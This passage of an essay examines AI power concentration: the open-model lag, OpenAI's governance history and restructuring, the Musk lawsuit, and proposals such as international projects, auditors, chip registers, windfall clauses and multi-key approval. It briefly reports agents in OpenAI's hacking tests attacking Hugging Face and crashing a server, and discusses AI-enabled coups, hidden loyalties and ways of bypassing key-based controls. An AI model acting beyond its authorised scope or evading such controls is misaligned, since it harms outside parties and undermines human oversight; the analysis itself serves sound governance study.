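Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured the lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, so open models were not catching up.

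*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and got a similar answer. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, so the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

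The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months if limits on chips and distillation continue.

But the lag may be the smaller part of the problem. If capability doubles every four months, a nine-month lead makes the leader about 4.8 times as capable. In the example of the two owners, the hardware differed by a factor of 10,000 even though neither owner was behind. These numbers measure different things and can't simply be multiplied together. Still, even an open model that matched the leaders at release would leave most of the inequality in that example in place.

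### What cheap models can prevent

The best reply to this objection is that people need only an alternative that is good enough and cheap enough, not one that matches the leaders. Both conditions have become easier to meet. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell in three years from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The price halved roughly every six months.

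At that rate, the owner who could afford 100 copies of a model would be able to afford 5,000 three years later. The larger owner could afford 50 million, so the ratio would not change. But 5,000 copies might be enough to do everything the smaller owner wants. Falling prices help people meet their own needs, but they don't help them catch up with a rival who pays the same lower prices.

Open models also push down prices directly, because almost any cloud company can offer them. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18 for the same model. It also reports that the average cost of a task in a standard set of tests was $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable.

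Suppose a company values a finished report at $6 if the leading model writes it and $5 if an open model does, and that the open model costs $0.95. Using the open model leaves the company $4.05 better off, so the company would pay at most $1.95 for the leading one. If the open model didn't exist or couldn't do the job, the company might pay almost $6. Open models therefore don't limit the leading model's price for the hardest work, which only the leading model can do.

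Some evidence suggests that this limit works in practice. Mozilla credits the open models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek with forcing other companies to cut their prices in 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They described a widespread fear that cheap open models would destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins, which would make little sense if customers could not switch.

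Customers are willing to switch in at least one market. On OpenRouter, a service that lets them choose among many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in early July 2026, according to a report cited by @IT. But OpenRouter's users probably shop around more than most customers. The figure also measures use in tokens, and Business Standard notes that open models lead on OpenRouter in tokens but not in the number of requests.

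Refusing people access is also less effective when they have alternatives. Hindustan Times says the American government's unpredictable approach to granting access to Fable and OpenAI's Sol was encouraging customers to adopt Chinese open models. A company that loses access to the best AI but can switch to one from a few months earlier is only inconvenienced. Without a replacement, it might have to do whatever the supplier or government asked.

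This protection works when people want AI to do something for them and an older model can do it well enough. It is much weaker in a contest, because a bank that defends itself with an older model may lose to a thief with a newer one. It also does little to restrain a company that keeps its best AI for its own use, because that company would have no customers to lose. It might use the AI to trade shares, design weapons or train a successor.

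### Who pays for free models?

The limit on prices and refusals also depends on a steady supply of new open models, which cost a lot to make. @IT quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, as saying that their developers often have no clear way to pay for them. Bostrom described one way in 2017, using the example of a mining company. The company can profit from a technique that it lets everyone copy if the technique opens up ore deposits it already owns.

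Several developers of open models are in a similar position. According to RedMonk's analysis, Nvidia hopes its open models will help it sell hardware, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. Because these companies sell computing power, they have good reason to spread their models as widely as possible but no reason to give away the computing power itself. If Bostrom was right about hardware, they will not lose much power by giving away their models.

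Other developers have become less open with their models. Meta released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model while licensing a much smaller one freely. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons are now more often commercial than safety-related. People can keep the models they have, but they need new ones to stay within a few months of the leaders, and they can't force developers to release them.

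## What became of OpenAI's plan to prevent control by one party?

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a developer that set out to spread AI widely and then became much less open. Its founders hoped that if many people had AI, nobody could use it to dominate the rest. Much of their private correspondence became public through a lawsuit that one of them, Elon Musk, brought against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, on the forum LessWrong, collects emails from the court case and from OpenAI's own posts. The emails are strong evidence of what the founders thought at the time, though each side had reason to release the ones that helped it.

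### Who would decide what to share?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five would be Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk agreed to the plan.

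By November the proposed board was Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. So before the launch, the founders already planned to spread AI widely but let a few people, whom nobody else had chosen, decide what was safe to spread. This arrangement is close to the self-appointed elites that Goertzel and Pitt objected to. Three days before the announcement, Musk and Altman exchanged draft launch statements. Both drafts promised to spread AI "as broadly as possible", and neither included the safety check.

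Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, somebody sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay against open AI, asking for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that, on Alexander's assumptions, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. In his view, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed with Sutskever's answer, replying "Yup".

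After Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI quoted this exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) to show that he had never expected the company to give AGI away. That seems fair, but the quotation in the text of the post stops just before the remark about recruitment. That remark suggests that OpenAI was open at first partly because it was competing with Google for researchers. The founders did not keep their reservations entirely secret. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* acknowledging that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

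Bostrom's point about reversible openness applies well to OpenAI, which could stop sharing whenever it liked and so gave its rivals little reason to race less hard. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether teams believe a promise to share. In the model, halving the enmity between five uninformed teams cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If a promise to share would halve enmity when every team fully believed it, but the teams see only a one in five chance that the winner will keep it, enmity falls by a tenth and the chance of disaster is still about 56 per cent.

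### The cost of keeping up

Fear of misuse gave OpenAI a reason to publish less, but the cost of computing did more to change who owned it. The nonprofit announced $1 billion in funding because Musk wanted to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. It raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others.

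*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the emails in which the founders worked out that this was far too little. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that a university could once compete with Google, because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments at once. Researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in one large experiment, he said, so the smallest useful cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger. In July he estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, but that limit was roughly 70 times everything the nonprofit ever raised. By 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Altman was talking about hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions.

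Rivalry with China had the same effect. When Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman replied by outlining three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "Government project", with question marks for the date. He didn't explain how a government project would prevent one party from controlling AGI.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

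Once the founders agreed on a for-profit company, they had to settle who would control it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the chief executive job and absolute control. Musk described his terms more modestly in an email that September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that the board would soon grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people and his influence would fall to a quarter.

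The details would have let Musk keep control if he changed his mind about giving it up. He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would fill three seats, but nobody else could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. His appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, where they had a majority.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had been afraid to raise their concerns and had let the prospect of money influence them. They wrote that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but they thought he had shown during the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever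 and Brockman shared this worry, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They were applying to themselves the argument that people lose leverage when an organisation no longer needs them. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive.

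Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said Sutskever and Brockman could either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. He left in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI merge with his car company, Tesla. Their email is strong evidence that Sutskever and Brockman took the danger seriously, because it put their relationship with a major donor at risk. But refusing Musk control did not settle how OpenAI would restrain a later leader, and Altman later became chief executive.

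### Promises in writing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Hibbard had complained that nobody recognised AI's builders as humanity's agents, and OpenAI now claimed that role. But humanity had no way to enforce the duty, and OpenAI would judge how much concentration was undue. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It said publicly that it expected to publish less, as Sutskever had written privately two years earlier, but cited only safety and security as reasons.

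The following year OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in charge. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors could earn up to 100 times their original stake, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. If a $10 million stake grew to $10 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $9 billion. Such a cap would rarely affect an ordinary company, but it would matter a great deal if AGI made OpenAI's owners richer than any owners in history, which is the case its founders were worried about.

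OpenAI's need for computing power weakened its position in its dealings with Microsoft. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if it helped promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. By 2019 OpenAI needed far more computing power, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for this expensive resource.

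Also in 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls this fear misplaced but says the company learned from it to release AI gradually. If misuse had been the only reason for secrecy, finding that the danger was exaggerated should have made OpenAI more open, but it kept its later models closed. Caution may explain part of this, since those models were more capable, but selling access to them also brought in money. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training methods.

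OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it published two models called gpt-oss. Rivalry was again part of the reason, since Chinese companies were winning over developers with open models. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. OpenAI cannot take back the two open models, but releasing them did not commit it to releasing the weights of later ones.

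### The board that fired Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their most important power and dismissed Altman. They said he was "not consistently candid" with them but gave no details (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, after a change of directors (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

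The dispute was mainly about personal control, and it showed that the board's legal authority gave it little power without the staff's support. Sutskever and Brockman had expected the ability to leave to stop mattering near AGI, but in 2023 employees could still overrule the board by threatening to leave. German officials stopped Kapp from seizing power in 1920 by refusing to work for him, whereas OpenAI's staff kept Altman in his job by threatening to stop work. Employees are a check only on leaders they want to stop, and OpenAI's staff also had a financial interest in the company. Outsiders cannot judge whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because the directors explained too little.

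### Who owns OpenAI now?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares and run charities. OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would find simpler. Part of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on such a change, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*.

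More than 30 people, including Nobel laureates and former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Two of the signatories describe the letter in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*. OpenAI changed the plan after talks with both attorneys general and completed it in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics, compares the old structure, the proposal and the result:

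| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, with a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

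After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

OpenAI defends the result by arguing that its mission needs both money and protection, and now has both. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) stresses that the nonprofit "remains in control". The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion and would grow if the company succeeded, and the nonprofit planned to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) supports much of this. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when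 OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.

Not For Private Gain considers this much better than the proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main worry is that the two boards have the same members except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. The directors who are supposed to supervise the company therefore mostly supervise themselves.

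Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. If votes followed the ownership figures, the shareholders other than the nonprofit would together have 74 per cent, enough to remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement. Without Microsoft, they would have only 47 per cent, which is too little to remove anyone.

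The nonprofit also has a reason to hurry, because it gets its extra shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. From the 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that means reaching roughly $5 trillion, or growing about 17 per cent a year. The critics fear that this incentive could make the nonprofit's safety committee less willing to delay a model.

The largest losses concern AGI. OpenAI has dropped the profit cap, and the nonprofit has lost its right to govern AGI, a technology that Microsoft's licence used to exclude. In 2016 Sutskever thought OpenAI could stop sharing its science because everyone would still share the benefits. The cap was the company's most specific promise about those benefits, and it proved reversible too. But outsiders with legal authority limited the changes OpenAI could make. The nonprofit must now give California at least 21 days'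 notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control. This makes OpenAI's remaining promises more credible than those its founders made in 2015, when nobody had to approve a change of plan.

### Does the nonprofit use its power?

Kolter testified in 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this in a September review but finds no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October.

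The attack on Hugging Face that summer was a harder test. OpenAI's security responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June but said there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee. Its power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents attacked from inside OpenAI's own tests. The committee would have had to know about the earlier warnings and be willing to stop the tests.

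### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking the $38 million he had donated and building an $800 billion business that abandoned the mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. One of his lawyers compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The emails give both sides some support, since Musk backed a for-profit company in 2017 but assumed he would control it.

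In May 2026 nine jurors in California decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors decided only the question of timing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

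The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises. It also reveals a weakness in relying on donors to enforce them, because the most important promises are about what happens when somebody builds AGI, and a donor's time to sue can run out long before then.

### What OpenAI promises now

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better. He promised to resist putting power "in the hands of the few", a phrase he had also used in his 2015 draft of the launch statement. OpenAI (2026) repeated the pledge in its June public policy agenda.

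Altman's method for preventing concentrated power has changed more than his language. In 2015 OpenAI planned to publish its research, which other people could keep and build on. It now mainly offers access to AI that it controls. Altman wants democratic processes rather than laboratories alone to make important decisions about AI, but he did not describe a process that could overrule OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not propose many competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power. OpenAI could therefore supply nearly everyone and still call the result decentralised.

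Altman also wrote that the company might sometimes have to make society safer by limiting what people can do with AI, and he promised to explain any change in its principles. Such explanations are useful, but rivals deciding whether to race would want to know that the company can't change those principles.

### Would another company have done better?

No single party controlled advanced AI in 2026, so in one sense the founders have not failed. OpenAI may deserve some of the credit, because it gave Google a strong competitor and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. It may also have made the race to build advanced AI faster and more dangerous. We can't tell which effect was larger, because we don't know what Google would have done without OpenAI.

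One company's history also isn't enough to separate the effects of OpenAI's need for computers, its rivals and its founders' ambitions, since all three favoured a large company with private investors. The case shows that people who sincerely fear an AGI dictatorship can still create a company in which a few people make the main decisions, but it doesn't show that they had no choice.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind did not have to look for investors after Google bought it in 2014, because Google could pay for its computers. But Google also had the final say. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly so that one company would not control powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021.

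Anthropic raised money from investors and tried to limit their power in advance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors once the trust's powers have fully taken effect. Because the trustees own no shares in the company, they have less financial reason to favour speed than OpenAI's nonprofit, which has a stake of $130 billion. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so its independence would be hardest to keep if the investors united against it.

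## Could authority be shared without giving away the models?

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust each divide authority within its own company, where investors keep some power over the people meant to restrain them. Other proposals would bring in outsiders, such as governments, inspectors or the public as a shareholder. These proposals would leave the most dangerous models in few hands but divide the decisions about those models or the money made from them.

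### One project instead of several

A government could merge its leading AI companies into a single national project run by people who answer to elected officials. The best argument for this is that it would allow more time to make AI safe to control. A company with a seven-week lead could not expect to stay ahead if it took the six months that Bostrom imagined for finishing an AI's control system. But a merged American project would be about seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals, so it could take those six months and still have a lead of about a month.

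The lead that gives the project time to be careful also gives it power over other countries, and the project would have no rivals left at home.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would be lost if one project replaced several competing ones. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, so a single project could more easily hide secret loyalties in its AI. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI, because no competitor would be selling something similar. And it would probably work more closely with the government, since a president dealing with several projects would have less time for each. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other.

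The project's designers could try to replace what competition used to provide by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the project's leaders could abandon them without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that convincingly explained why a very powerful project would keep obeying its own checks.

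The extra time might not last either. China could merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the American model. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had promoted to voters as a way to beat China. Forethought is very unsure, but thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good. The argument about power seems stronger than the one about racing, because a merger removes domestic rivals whatever China does.

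### A project owned by several countries

An international project would try to keep the extra time while dividing the power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a related interview, Forethought discusses an "Intelsat model", named after the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. This model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure, while other proposals treat it as a weapon or a science project. One version is a US-led coalition whose member governments vote on what to do.

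The other members' power depends on the voting rules. Suppose the United States has 55 votes out of 100. If a simple majority decides everything, the other members' votes never matter. If training a more powerful model takes 67 votes, the United States needs allies with at least 12 votes, and members with a combined 34 votes can block the training.

These votes would protect the other members only as long as the host country respected them. If the data centres were in Texas, an American president could ignore the treaty and send soldiers to take them over. Allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment could refuse to supply more, but the president would already have the AI. Sastry and colleagues list a possible technical safeguard, hardware that will not carry out a risky training run without several parties' consent. That would be harder to ignore than a vote, but it would not stop somebody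 who seized a finished model from running it.

Countries outside the project would have no vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether a large enough intelligence explosion would turn the first AGI project into a de facto world government. If that happened, the coalition's founders would have decided which countries had a say in governing the world. Admitting China would make the project more representative and might end the main race, but would make agreement much harder. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished research that the organisation does not plan to continue.

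### Inspectors and chip rules

Governments could instead leave AI with private developers and have outsiders monitor the companies. An auditor examines a company's controls from time to time, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow its tests as they happen. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let a suspicious evaluation continue. An annual audit might have discovered this months later. An embedded evaluator might have objected at the time, but the objection would have helped only if the company had to act on it or the evaluator could alert somebody with the power to stop the test.

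Evaluators also need to know which projects to examine. Computing power is a useful clue because large data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues consider requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs and keeping an international register of AI chips. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip for a data centre, so a regulator could track those chips without tracking people's phones and laptops.

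Aguirre wants governments to go further and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. He would also make developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems pay for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid accidents, but a company that had taken over the government would not have to worry about being sued. If the cap applied to the government too, it would prevent anyone from building an AI strong enough to take over.

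Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would have covered Grok 4 but missed Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4 even though its training used about a seventeenth of the threshold. Sastry and colleagues expect the computing power needed for any given ability to keep falling, while the most capable models continue to need a great deal. If they are right, chip rules are better suited to restraining the leading developers than to preventing misuse, because a model can still be dangerous long after better models exist.

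### A share of the profits

A company could keep control of its AI and share the proceeds. In a 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. Making the promise early costs a company little because it will probably never earn that much.

Suppose a contract requires a company to pay out 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion and the company earns $3.2 trillion, its profit is $2 trillion over the threshold, so it owes $400 billion. That is $50 for each of eight billion people, which would mean far more to a subsistence farmer than to a lawyer in Chicago. The company's directors decide whether to sign, and courts would have to enforce the contract. It could fail if the company moved its profits to a business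 that had not signed, or became too powerful for any court to enforce a judgment against it.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes in the largest AI companies as well as money from them. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on these companies, payable in shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation.

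The bill promises both money and control, and the two could conflict. Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion, so an annual dividend of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. But TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, and a company with no profits can't easily pay dividends. If the fund raised the money by selling 5 per cent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years. Voters might also resent a commission that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, because the delay could reduce their payments.

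With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. But the president, who already commands the army, would also choose the commissioners. TAG24 reports that critics contrast the plan with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which may own no more than 10 per cent of any public company. A similar limit would give the public much of the financial benefit without making the government the dominant owner.

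TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had no other official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. The general idea of sharing AI's gains with the public has much wider support. The Trump administration has considered taking stakes in AI companies, and AP mentions that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income. But citizens would get no say in how a company used its AI unless they held shares that came with votes.

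### Nobody in command alone

The AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe depend on a very small group controlling powerful AI. A company or ministry could make this harder by requiring several people to approve any dangerous use and by keeping records that none of them can erase. Suppose five people hold keys to the AI and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. A corrupt keyholder might approve something terrible or block something necessary, such as the defence of a hospital network.

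| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the AI | Chance that corrupt holders can block its proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys reduces both risks from 10 per cent with a single keyholder to less than 1 per cent. But the holders have to be independent. If a chief executive can appoint and dismiss all five, they may do whatever the chief executive wants, and five keys are then hardly safer than one. The holders also need to understand what they are approving, which is difficult if the only explanation comes from the person making the request. And an engineer who can change the software that checks the keys can bypass the check.

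A general could also get around the rule by keeping a secret copy of the model on a military network where no keyholder would think to look. A register of chips would help, because a large hidden copy needs a lot of hardware.

### Who restrains the new authority?

Every arrangement that restrains an AI company gives power to somebody else, such as the head of a national project, the host of an international one, the seven commissioners or the official who controls the chips. That official can shut down an opposition party's data centre as well as a dangerous training run. Sastry and colleagues favour regulating computing power, but they warn that centralised control over it could help a government suppress dissent, and that companies might try to use the state's new powers for their own ends.

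Companies could achieve the regulatory capture that Hibbard feared without bribing anyone. If only the developers understand their models, officials will tend to rely on what the developers tell them. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* relays a report that makes this criticism of the American government, which still cannot assess advanced AI independently.

Experts also doubt that moderate measures would be enough. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts saw a more than 10 per cent chance that the centralisation of power would have catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards. A loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so this isn't quite a forecast of dictatorship. The experts also thought AI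 developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing AI's risks, which in this case means relying on the institutions most likely to gain from centralised power.

One reply is that the power to stop an AI is much less dangerous than the power to use it. Yudkowsky distinguished off switches from steering wheels, and governments could apply that distinction to institutions. A chip regulator that can halt a training run but has no AI of its own can't use AI to run the country. It could still help a favoured company by halting only that company's rivals, so someone else has to be able to overrule it. Sastry and colleagues suggest judicial review, whistleblower protection, inspectors general (officials who investigate their own agency) and public reports on what the regulator does.

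Openness about how people use an AI can also help, even when the model stays secret. A court or a parliamentary committee could see that a ministry had ordered ten thousand copies of an AI to study journalists without learning how to build the AI. Sastry and colleagues also hope for technology that would let an inspector check whether a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it. If it worked, a regulator could enforce the rules without collecting secrets that it might abuse or leak. But it would detect only violations of existing rules, so someone would first have to write a rule against spying on journalists.

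The rules also have to bind governments, and this is probably the hardest part. Governments will want exemptions for military data centres, where inspections could expose secrets, but those are the most likely places for an AI that can replace soldiers. Courts can restrain a president only if officials carry out their rulings. Once AI has replaced most of those officials, it may be too late to introduce the rules.

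These replies partly answer the objection. Several bodies that can each veto a decision are safer than one that can act unchecked, because a would-be ruler has to win over or defeat all of them. But the model's owner and the government could still be allied, and few regulators could resist both.

### What the rules of 2026 restrain

The most prominent American measure is a voluntary, one-page agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor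 or evaluator would also check it, and an independent committee of the company's board would make sure any problems were fixed.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called the arrangement self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027.

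The accord may gain some legal force anyway. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A victim of an AI accident might then argue in court that a developer was careless because it did less than the accord requires.

But the accord deals almost entirely with accidents and misuse. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends. If a chief executive used a perfectly obedient AI to gather damaging information about senators, and the AI stayed within its authorised systems, it could pass every check on whether models are hacking, helping to make weapons or disobeying instructions. In Bostrom's terms, the accord addresses the control problem but not the political one.

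Embedded evaluators could restrain a company's leaders more, because they might see from the inside how those leaders use its AI. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much this restrains either company depends on whether the evaluators can look beyond safety tests, publish what they find without permission and stay if the company wants them gone. Illinois has put audits into law, so the companies it covers can't choose to drop them, but an audit of safety measures does little to stop an owner from misusing a safe model.

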